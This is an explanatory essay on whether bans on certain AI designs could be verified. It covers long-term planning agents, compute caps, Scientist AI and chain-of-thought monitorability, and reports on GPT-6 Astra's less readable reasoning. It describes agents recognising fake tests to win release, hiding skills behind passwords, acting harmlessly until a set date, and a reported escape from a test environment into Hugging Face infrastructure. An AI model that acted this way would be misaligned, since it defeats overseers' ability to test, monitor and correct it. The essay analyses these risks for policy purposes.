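# Restricting the creation of certain AI designs: whether it can be done, and whether weak unverified systems matter if the strongest can be audited

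## What it means to restrict an AI design, and why weaker systems come into it

A design restriction is a rule against building AI systems that have a stated property. It applies before anyone uses the system, even if every user would behave well. Some researchers want such a rule for AI agents that can plan capably over long periods, others for models whose reasoning people cannot read. Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bills against superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in most fields.

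The value of a rule against an AI design depends on whether anyone can define the design clearly enough, and inspect for it well enough, to enforce the rule. It also depends on whether it matters if weaker systems, those clearly less capable than the best of their time, escape the rule.

### How developers make a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the code that runs them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, lists three inputs to a model: data, algorithms and compute. Data is the text or other material the model learns from, algorithms are the code that turns this material into a model, and compute is the hardware that does the arithmetic.

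Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output scores well on a measure the developer has chosen. Because no engineer writes the weights by hand, nobody can tell from the design exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Developers usually add fine-tuning, a further round of training that shapes the model's behaviour. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It gives a rough idea of a project's size.

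Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. According to Harack and colleagues, creating the largest models in 2025 took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, but a few thousand dollars and consumer hardware were enough to make small changes to a published model.

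In an audit, an independent party examines a system and its developer, with enough access to check the developer's safety claims. Verification is broader and includes any method, from satellite pictures to on-site inspectors, that gives one party good reason to be confident that another is following a rule. The parties may be a regulator and a company, or two governments that do not trust each other.

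### Five things a rule can attach to

An AI assistant that runs a household might answer e-mail, order groceries, pay bills and have access to the front-door camera. A legislator worried about this assistant could regulate its use, its behaviour, its capabilities, its design or the research behind it. An inspector would have to look in a different place to enforce each kind of rule.

A rule about use restricts what people do with an AI system, and the system itself could stay as it is. For example, a rule might forbid a landlord from having an AI assistant record when tenants come and go. An inspector would check the landlord's instructions to the assistant, the stored footage and the tenants' complaints. The European Union's AI Act restricts AI-based video surveillance in this way. Penalties for misuse typically come after the fact, according to *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article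 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI.

The same article treats behaviour separately, as what a system must not do whatever a person has asked. Suppose the owner reasonably asks the assistant to find out who keeps taking the parcels, and it films the neighbours all day. Nobody has misused it. To catch this, an inspector would need logs of the system's actions, and would probably want to stage a few missing parcels as a test. Russell and the other council members think that rules on behaviour may call for design requirements before release as well as penalties afterwards. They also want the forbidden behaviour to be well defined and measurable, and concede that some of the behaviours they propose forbidding don't meet that standard. For instance, whether an answer amounts to advice on weapons of mass destruction depends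 on what the person asking intends and already knows.

The assistant's capabilities are what it could do if it tried, or if somebody made it try. A rule might require that it be unable to break into the neighbours' computers, even if it has never shown any sign of doing so. The inspector has to run tests, and it is far easier to show that a skill is present than that it is absent. If the assistant breaks in, it has the skill, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, the inspector may have tested it badly, or the developer may have hidden the skill. Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could hide a skill by training a model to perform poorly until a query contains a secret password.

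An AI's design includes its architecture (how the parts of the model fit together and pass information), its training method and its degree of autonomy. For the household assistant, a legislator might forbid developers to train it with rewards based on the family's bank balance a year later. Other rules might require an architecture that does its working in words, or stop the assistant from acting for more than a day without a person's approval. An inspector who visited the house would learn little about compliance with the first two rules, because the developer has the evidence, in the training code, data, training records and weights. The limit on autonomy is visible in the home, but it may be easy to remove, since a buyer with some technical skill could write a short program that gives the approval automatically.

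A rule can also apply before any such assistant exists, by forbidding research on, say, methods for training assistants with year-long goals. Inspectors then have to find out what a laboratory's staff are working on, which experiments they have run, and who pays for them. A laboratory can give a convincing account of one team's work but, as Harack and colleagues point out, it will struggle to prove that no other team exists. There is a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, partly because offensive and defensive work are hard to tell apart and inspectors would have had to collect information, possibly including trade secrets, from the civilian biotechnology industry.

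People who propose restricting a design often fear a behaviour or a capability, and they target the design so that they can act before any harm occurs. The design is then a proxy for what they fear, and it can be a poor one. The restriction may rule out a harmless assistant because its training rewarded a healthy bank balance, while allowing a training method that produces an assistant able to plan a year ahead.

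### Why a design is harder to observe than a factory or a warhead

Arms control has mostly dealt with large objects. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because governments did not believe a rival could hide a naval build-up. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, they did use inspectors. An inspector can count, weigh and measure missiles from the outside.

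Satellite images can show a data centre, and an analyst can use them to estimate its size and perhaps the type of hardware inside. But they can't show which AI design is being trained there, because a model is software and the same chips can train a permitted household assistant or a forbidden one. Harack and colleagues conclude that outside observation, even with the help of intelligence agencies, cannot reliably verify rules about what a computer is computing.

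Copying makes matters worse, because a model's weights are data, and it is very hard to account for every copy of data. When a state destroys a missile in front of witnesses, they know it has one fewer, but a developer who deletes a model may have another copy on a drive somewhere.

A design restriction should ideally stop a system before it exists, but some of the properties people want to forbid appear only in the finished model. The training code determines how the weights will change, but an inspector can't tell from it what the model will have learnt by the end. The inspector may therefore need to see both the code and the finished model. Developers badly want to keep the code secret because it may contain their most valuable discoveries, and an inspector who learns enough to verify it may also learn enough to copy it. Harack and colleagues call this general conflict the transparency-security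 tradeoff, and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Inspection may still work, because training a large model takes specialised chips, which are physical objects in limited supply. The more of their chips' work a developer or a state can account for, the less capacity remains for a secret project. On this basis, Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so within a few years, given serious effort. They are most optimistic about large models. Small models and modified versions of published ones require far fewer chips and much less money and electricity, so weaker systems are the most likely to escape detection.

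### When weaker systems matter

According to the frontier-sufficiency argument, weaker AI systems that nobody has checked are a less pressing concern if independent auditors have examined the strongest systems of the day and those systems are safe. Its premises are that weaker systems can do less damage and that the stronger ones can help contain it.

How reassuring this is depends on the reason for the restriction. One common reason is fear of losing control, which here means that an AI system pursues aims of its own and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. In that case, the system's strength matters a great deal. A household assistant with bad aims and modest skills will probably be stopped quickly, because the bank queries a payment or the owner notices and switches it off. An assistant that can out-plan the owner, the bank and its own developer is far more dangerous, even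 with the same aims. A regulator with this fear therefore has good reason to start with the strongest systems. Similarly, one reason Harack and colleagues give for rules on model size is that the largest models seem to produce many of the most salient risks.

A system's strength matters much less if the fear is of creating beings that can suffer, or whose claim to moral consideration nobody can settle. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, suggested that developers should create only AI systems whose moral status is clear one way or the other. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, named this the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle and advised developers not to build an AI system while it is doubtful whether the system would be owed roughly as much moral consideration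 as a person. People who wrongly gave such systems full standing might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, and people who wrongly withheld it might enslave or kill beings who deserve as much consideration as they do. A system's status may be unclear because it feels intense pleasure and pain but lacks higher cognition, so limited intelligence does not exempt it from the policy. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure, however, whether a similar policy should cover AI with claims like those of animals. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at, or knowingly risks, "synthetic phenomenology", which is conscious experience in artificial systems. The proposal's red line is intentionally creating artificial conscious selves, "however rudimentary". Metzinger sees no necessary link between intelligence and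 consciousness, and infers that a system of fairly low intelligence might suffer intensely. If Metzinger is right, auditing every frontier system would not show whether a weak household assistant that runs in millions of homes can feel distress.

Both proposals are hard to turn into a rule that an inspector could apply. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, objects that people cannot agree even on which systems' consciousness is uncertain. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others do not, so there is no agreed point at which the ban would begin. Anyone who set out to build clearly sentient machines would also probably have to build machines whose sentience is unclear first, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

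McClelland would instead have inspectors look for valenced states, which are internal states that would feel good or bad if the system were conscious. If sharks cannot represent colour at all, a biologist can rule out colour experience in sharks without deciding whether they are conscious. Similarly, an AI system without valenced states could not suffer, whether or not it is conscious. Assessing valence is still difficult, but McClelland expects research to reduce the uncertainty, which he does not expect for consciousness. Metzinger had already sketched a related approach, with four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, have states that represent something as bad for it, and be unable to experience those states as mere representations. Engineers could then aim for architectures that fail at least one condition. A rule requiring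 this would be a design restriction in the full sense, but Metzinger offers the conditions as a first working concept, and they are far from a test that an inspector could run.

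## The proposal not to build capable long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, argued that governments should prevent loss of control by forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. Its five authors included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

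### What a long-term planning agent is

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal. The article defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects plan A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The household assistant that a developer trains on the family's bank balance a year later would qualify. A weather model would not, because it makes no plans, nor would a robot vacuum cleaner, because it plans only a few seconds ahead. The definition gives no minimum horizon.

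It also does not describe a system that is bound to do harm. Michael Cohen, the lead author, said on a 2024 podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even magnificent. But nobody knows how to build those and avoid the harmful ones.

The main worry is about reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes to get more of it. If people can withhold the reward, an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to make sure they can't. Cohen and colleagues think long-term planning agents have this incentive however developers train them.

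In earlier work, Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne had set out conditions under which an agent would probably try to take control. It must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must gather information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It must consider it possible that interfering with the source of its reward would bring a high reward, and it must be able to test this with little loss. It must also have some way to take over successfully. Such an agent could set its own reward to the maximum and then work to prevent interruptions. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, so the agent would always have a reason to take further precautions, and human extinction would be a likely side effect.

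The condition about interfering with the reward is open to doubt. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences for life, and Cohen concedes that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He expects capable reinforcement learners to differ from people in this respect, because reinforcement learning selects for whatever earns reward. If trained agents turned out to resemble people instead, the argument would not apply to them.

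### Why testing would not settle the matter

A developer might reply that the sensible course is to build the agent, test it and release it only if it passes. Cohen and colleagues think that tests are unlikely to uncover the danger. With the steps that Cohen filled in on the podcast, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable long-term planning agent may have an incentive to escape human control, and if so it will take an opportunity that it expects to succeed.
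2. To find out whether a particular agent would do this, a tester must give it either a real opportunity or a fake one.
3. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it, and the test itself causes the disaster.
4. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent can recognise the test and behave well in order to win its release.
5. A clean test result is therefore poor evidence that the agent is safe.
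6. Nobody has another reliable way to show that it is safe.
7. Developers should not build an agent that could escape human control unless they can show that it would not.

It follows that developers should not build such agents for now. The argument depends mainly on premise 4. If testers could always build a convincing fake, they could watch an agent try to escape, switch it off and learn something important without great risk. Cohen accepts this and expects the method to work for a while. But he argues that it will fail with the first agent that sees through the fake, and that testers will get no warning from years of successful tests on weaker agents. Suppose testers give the household assistant a mock bank with a badly guarded transfer system. A weak assistant may try to move the money. A stronger one may notice that every payment clears within a second, and leave the money alone.

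An agent might not even need to spot the fake. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that an agent could act harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer will have released it.

Premise 4 is a claim about capability, so the argument supports banning only agents capable enough to defeat the tests, not weaker ones that testers can still fool. It does not establish where that threshold is. Premise 6 could stop being true if people could reliably read an agent's plans as it formed them, because they would then have evidence that did not depend on its behaviour.

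Premise 3 has become less hypothetical. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test was meant to be self-contained but had a real way out. The incident supports premise 4 much less, because OpenAI did find out what its models would do.

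### What the rule would forbid, and how a regulator would apply it

On the podcast, Cohen described the core of the law as the definition plus some proxies for capability. The law would bar developers from building a long-term planning agent that exceeded the proxies until someone found a way to verify that it would be safe. In the article, Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent unlawful development. For other countries, Cohen suggested treaties or restrictions on their access to the necessary resources. As interim steps, he mentioned export controls on hardware and more openness about the safety tests that large companies run.

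Because the authors distrust tests, they judge capability by what went into a system. In a passage Osogami quotes, they would treat a system as dangerously capable if its developer had used enough resources that it could have the dangerous capabilities. Regulators would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate what resources and training would produce them. Osogami notes that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest, and that they set no threshold. When the interviewer asked Cohen about one, he mentioned an exponent somewhere in the twenties, or maybe the thirties, depending on the next few years of progress.

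For comparison, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, on the grounds that even a perfect imitation of a human essay-writer produces only essays a human could have written. He admits the rule would still restrict some harmless systems. Better research could narrow the rule, but he thinks governments should not wait for it.

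Osogami agrees that nobody should build the most capable planners but thinks training compute is the wrong measure, because much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation during inference. Inference compute is also hard to count, because several people may run copies of the same agent in parallel, one run may reuse the stored results of another, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between inference and training. Osogami would instead limit the number of actions an agent may take on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the regulator would allow sequences of T.

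This is easy to measure, but Osogami's own example counts against it, because an agent that waits for a set date would have a clean record at every length up to that date. Osogami's limit would also be as easy to get around as the household assistant's one-day limit.

### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws a different line in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine very high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). This definition excludes a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable, and a highly capable general system that can do little on its own initiative.

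Aguirre wants to prevent both AGI and superintelligence, by somewhat different means. He proposes hard caps to prevent superintelligence, starting at 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any output of a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for its running speed. The computation cap was more than any developer had used when he wrote, and is about 25 times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. A system running constantly at the maximum speed would reach that cap in about four months. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, which is roughly the speed of a thousand Nvidia H100 chips.

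Aguirre concedes that the caps are unlikely to stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless governments set them quite low, so he relies at first on liability for AGI. Companies that create or host a system with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for the harm it did even if nobody could prove them at fault. In some cases individuals would face criminal liability. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre expects most companies to respond by not building AGI until they can control it. Courts could also halt dangerous projects, and a licensing system would later require safety guarantees before companies could develop systems in the highest tier.

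The two proposals would treat some systems differently. A program that only plans a country's power grid thirty years ahead is a long-term planning agent but is too narrow to be an AGI, so only Cohen's proposal would restrict it. A near-perfect imitation of a brilliant, independent-minded engineer might have all three of Aguirre's properties, but Cohen's proposal would allow it.

Aguirre's caps have the advantage that compute is measurable. He says that the relevant chips already have the features needed for a first version of the controls, but Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that monitoring through these features lacks even working prototypes. Better methods would also make the caps less effective. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by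 a factor of 2.5 a year. If that rate held for the most capable systems, a result that took 10^27 FLOP would take about 10^25 FLOP five years later.

### Scientist AI as something to build instead

A ban would be easier to accept if developers could get most of the benefits from another design. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of actions a system can take. They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers that come with humans losing control, so removing one should prevent most of those dangers. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals and do nothing except report probabilities.

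The proposed system combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. In principle, each question has one correct probability given the data and the starting assumptions, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for some forecasts as if the system did not exist, so that a prediction about an election, for example, cannot become self-fulfilling.

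The training data is also handled unusually. If a company says its product is safe, the system records that the company said so and treats the product's safety as a separate question. *AI Safety* (2026), which gives this example, also describes the training as "consequence-invariant", meaning that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world but is not rewarded in training for causing the change. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit developing the design, contrasts this with present assistants, which learn to please their users and so learn to choose what they write for its effects.

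In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a team led by Bengio has since proved that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The result applies to a real training run only if the assumptions hold there. It also covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, so someone could still make the predictor part of an agent.

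### From predictor to agent

Suppose the owner of an online shop has a predictor of this kind. At first the owner asks it single questions, such as how likely a 5% price cut is to raise the year's profit, and decides what to do with the answers. The predictor is not a long-term planning agent, because it makes no plans and has no goal for the shop.

Then the owner writes down a thousand plans for the year, asks the predictor how likely each is to reach a profit target, and picks the one with the highest probability. The predictor works as before, but the owner now uses it to rank plans against a goal. A person still has to carry out the plan and can refuse to.

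Finally, the owner writes a short program that drafts the plans, has the predictor evaluate them, carries out the first step of the best one through the shop's bank account and e-mail, feeds the results back in and starts again. The combined system chooses plan A over plan B when it predicts that plan A will do more for a given goal over a year. The program adds a goal and affordances to the predictor's intelligence without changing any of its weights. If the predictor is capable enough, this turns the system into the forbidden design.

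Bengio and colleagues describe much the same construction and warn that a user could build it by accident. Cohen's exemption for human imitators might cover the program if it instead predicted what a competent shop manager would do next and did that, a change that could take only one line of text.

Few people outside the shop could tell which program was running. An inspector at the developer's offices would find the training code and weights of a permitted predictor. If the developer hosts the predictor, its staff might notice thousands of related questions arriving day and night, though the owner could spread them over several accounts. With an open-weight predictor, the staff would see nothing. Customers would see prices change, as they do in any shop. Only someone with the owner's code or logs could be sure, so a rule aimed at the companies that train models would not cover the person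 who made the agent. Aguirre's strict liability would have a similar gap, since it applies to those who create or host models, not end users.

A deeper dispute is whether the predictor is as different from an agent as its designers suppose. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that an AI which classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves". A defender replied that training puts systems on a spectrum, from those rewarded for a company's share price over several years to those scored directly on their answers, regardless of what the answers go on to cause. A powerful agent's outputs are worrying because they change to get around whatever people do to stop it, whereas a truthful predictor gives the same answer whatever its user intends to do with it.

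That is a safety advantage, and the chess example doesn't undermine it. But the defender also thought that a loop connecting the predictor to the world could, in principle, easily produce dangerous agency. A ban on training certain agents would therefore also need a rule about assembling them.

### Whether anyone would settle for a tool

The shop owner had a good reason to write the program, because it works all night without waiting for approval. A tool AI, by contrast, gives information and leaves the action to people. Gwern Branwen argued more generally in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents will beat tools in the market because they act faster and better. Branwen also argued that agents will become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more from them.

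Safer designs tend to give up something useful. Cohen once proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and optimizes only for the reward it receives before the door opens. He told the Center for AI Policy that developers could build it, but that it could not deal with the economy at high speed. Bengio and colleagues write that commercial and military competition selects for more autonomous systems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio granted that the world is demanding and building agents with goals.

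Bengio answered in the interview that a predictor can make those agents safer in the short term by improving the monitors that companies already place around them. For example, if an agent proposed to install a software patch, the predictor would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the system would block the patch if that chance exceeded a set limit. This reply is practical, but it gives up the original ban because it assumes that the agents exist. Bengio and colleagues also say that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. If Branwen is right that agents learn faster, the predictor's developers will need extra computing power to keep up.

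The 2025 paper argues that science does not need agents, because a non-agentic system can turn probabilities into good experimental designs for people to carry out. It also suggests that a safe source of most of AI's benefits might make it easier for countries to agree on limits. It describes global coordination as the only way out of the competition, so the alternative design is meant to support regulation and cannot replace it. Aguirre's strict liability would also weaken the incentive to build agents, by making the most autonomous systems expensive to own. None of these replies shows that a tool would match an agent in an unregulated market.

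### Agents already in use

In 2024 the proposal mainly concerned systems that developers had not yet built. Cohen described the language models of the time as technically reinforcement learners, though weak ones that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. In March 2026, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt) said that agents which pursue complex goals with limited human oversight "have entered the mainstream". By the end of 2026, the best agents often completed programming work that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

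An agent that can finish a day's programming cannot necessarily escape human control and take over infrastructure, so many of these products might fall below the threshold Cohen has in mind. But they have made the threshold harder to set, because a regulator can no longer forbid a whole class of unfamiliar systems and must decide which version of a popular product is too capable to allow. The harmless systems that the rule bans by mistake would now include tools that businesses depend on.

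The rule would also have to cover agents already in service. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a hosted agent, limit how long it runs or require a person to approve certain actions. Enforcing these rules on operation would require people who can inspect logs and permissions as well as training runs. Gardhouse and colleagues, including Kolt, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, find the European Union's AI Act poorly suited to agents, partly because of how it divides monitoring and enforcement, how far it relies on industry to regulate itself and what resources governments give it. A ban on building agents would need much of the same oversight, because any customer with a sufficiently capable model and a short program can build one.

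## The proposal not to build models that reason in hidden states

The argument against testing long-term planning agents would be weaker if people could read an agent's plans as it formed them. They can to some extent, because most of the strongest models write text called a chain of thought while working on a problem, before they act or answer. Developers use other AI models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Some researchers therefore want developers to avoid designs that move the reasoning from this text into the model's internal numbers, which nobody can yet read reliably.

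### Why a transformer writes out long reasoning

Nearly all frontier systems use the transformer architecture. A transformer turns each token of text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic. After the last layer, the model picks a new token, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

While the model works on a new token, each layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. But a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough series of reasoning steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through the chain of thought at some point. A transformer is a little like a person who can do a hundred steps of arithmetic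 in their head before losing track, and who has to write down intermediate results for a longer calculation.

Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read the notes by default, though a model could in principle write them in a private code, because a model first learns to predict huge amounts of human text and so tends to use words in their ordinary senses. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning. They usually reward the final answer and not the text before it, so training puts less pressure on that text to look harmless. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that results from mid-2023 made the company confident it could scale up this training.

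Suppose the household assistant pays a plumber $400. The bank record looks the same whether the assistant paid because a pipe burst or because a fraudulent e-mail told it to. The chain of thought may show why the assistant is paying, and an automated monitor could then hold the payment. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written, in almost these terms, that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes a monitor of this kind would probably have caught its models' intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running.

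Chain-of-thought monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. It is most dependable when the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to, and a harmful act that takes little reasoning may not show up in the text. Even on hard tasks, a model may do the harmful part of its reasoning internally and write out only the rest.

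### Reasoning without writing

A developer can let a model reason without writing text by feeding the top layer's output directly back into the bottom layer. This is called latent reasoning. COCONUT, a research model from Meta, skips the choice of a token and feeds its final list of numbers, called a hidden state, back into the first layer. It can do this many times before it writes anything.

Other designs move only part of the reasoning into hidden states. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before each token, so it does more work between tokens but still writes a chain of thought. A full-bandwidth transformer writes text and also passes hidden states from each step to the next, so a chain of thought does not show that the reasoning went through it.

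A hidden state can carry far more information than a token. Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*), so each token it writes carries at most 18 bits. Its hidden state at each position is a list of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. Passing on the hidden state instead of the token therefore raises the maximum information carried about a thousandfold. Davies and Bearman see a competitive incentive to do this, because it could make models cheaper and more capable.

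### Requests to keep reasoning readable

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called readable reasoning an opportunity that developers could easily lose. They asked developers to create tests of how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They did not ask for a ban, so a developer considering an architecture without a readable chain of thought might decide against it, or go ahead and explain why. They also warned that committing firmly to today's form of reasoning could rule out better safety methods, such as training the reasoning itself.

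The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, was more specific about design. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) advised these developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other ways of inspecting a model offer similar insight. But the advice applies only "all else equal", and the Forum says other considerations may override it. A company could therefore follow the advice and still build a model that reasons in hidden states if it were much cheaper to run.

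Three policy researchers, Delaney, Guest and Araujo, had addressed this problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (September 2025). If readable reasoning costs more, no company wants to be the only one paying for it. The researchers call this extra cost the monitorability tax, and the remedy they propose depends on its size. Companies might manage a small tax through a joint voluntary commitment. For a larger one, a government could require readable reasoning in sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If companies might then move their research abroad or lose to foreign rivals, governments would need an international agreement.

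### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document on the model's safety, reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than that of the company's earlier models.

In the main tests, Astra did a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about how Astra had done it, such as whether a hint had influenced the result. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both, and OpenAI checked its answers against the known answers. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most text lengths. Monitors that saw both also generally did worse, while those that saw only the actions did better.

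OpenAI attributes most of the fall to shorter and less informative chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, but it remained in a few tests. Astra could also do many more tasks with no chain of thought. OpenAI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage without one may have grown about tenfold.

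OpenAI released the model because other tests suggested it was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal. The system card adds that OpenAI will not accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it does not state the limit.

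The technology news site The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used looping for part of the architecture, and safety experts feared that people would lose the ability to monitor how agents reason sooner as a result. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

Pachocki replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. Depth here means roughly the number of operations the model must perform one after another before it writes a token.

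If the figure is right, a scaled-up COCONUT could be thousands of times deeper than Astra. But a factor of two is not trivial, since Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models has hardly grown since GPT-4, with one very recent exception. OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

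Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether looping caused the fall in monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that looping does not itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds computation before the next token, as extra ordinary layers do, and a larger model might need fewer written steps for the same reason. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture does not explain this related change, but that statement does not cover the shorter chains. Google DeepMind has also described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible. Much of the decline might therefore have happened even with a ban on looping.

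### How to measure hidden depth

Pachocki's statement rested on a number that outsiders could not check and that he had not precisely defined. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have since proposed a definition, which builds on earlier work at Google DeepMind. They call it NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. The calculation goes as follows:

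1. Write the AI system as a circuit, a network of simple operations that each take two 32-bit values and produce one. The circuit may contain at most 10^26 operations, because with unlimited size even a very long computation fits into a shallow circuit.
2. Mark the natural-language-rooted nodes, which are the points where the system produces text that people can be expected to understand.
3. Trace the paths through the circuit that do not pass through a marked node. These are the opaque paths.
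4. Measure the longest opaque path. The NLS depth is its length in the shallowest permitted circuit that does the same computation.

The second step requires the most judgement. A node must meet three main criteria to count as natural-language-rooted. The first is that the developer started with a model that had learnt, at that node, to imitate material people understand, such as prose, computer code or images. The second is that the node produces only tokens whose meaning comes from that early training. COCONUT fails the second criterion because it passes on lists of numbers, and a model that reasons in newly invented tokens fails it too.

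Finally, the developer must not have altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. Without this criterion, a developer could translate hidden states into English words and back and claim that the model reasoned in English.

Sheffield and colleagues also point out that, under these criteria, a node does not count as natural-language-rooted if it lets backpropagation through. Backpropagation is the usual method of working out how to adjust a model's weights, and it runs backwards from the result through the calculations that led to it. In an ordinary transformer it stops where the model picks a token, but in COCONUT it continues through the hidden states, so training shapes them into whatever the later steps can best use, whether or not people can read them.

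### A worked example

Take a model with 100 layers, internal lists of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens of text. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the lists and S the length of the text in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from sums, since a circuit that adds numbers in pairs needs about log₂ n rounds to add n of them. Here log₂ d is 13 and log₂ S is 17, so each layer has a depth of 52 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole stack has a depth of 8,600.

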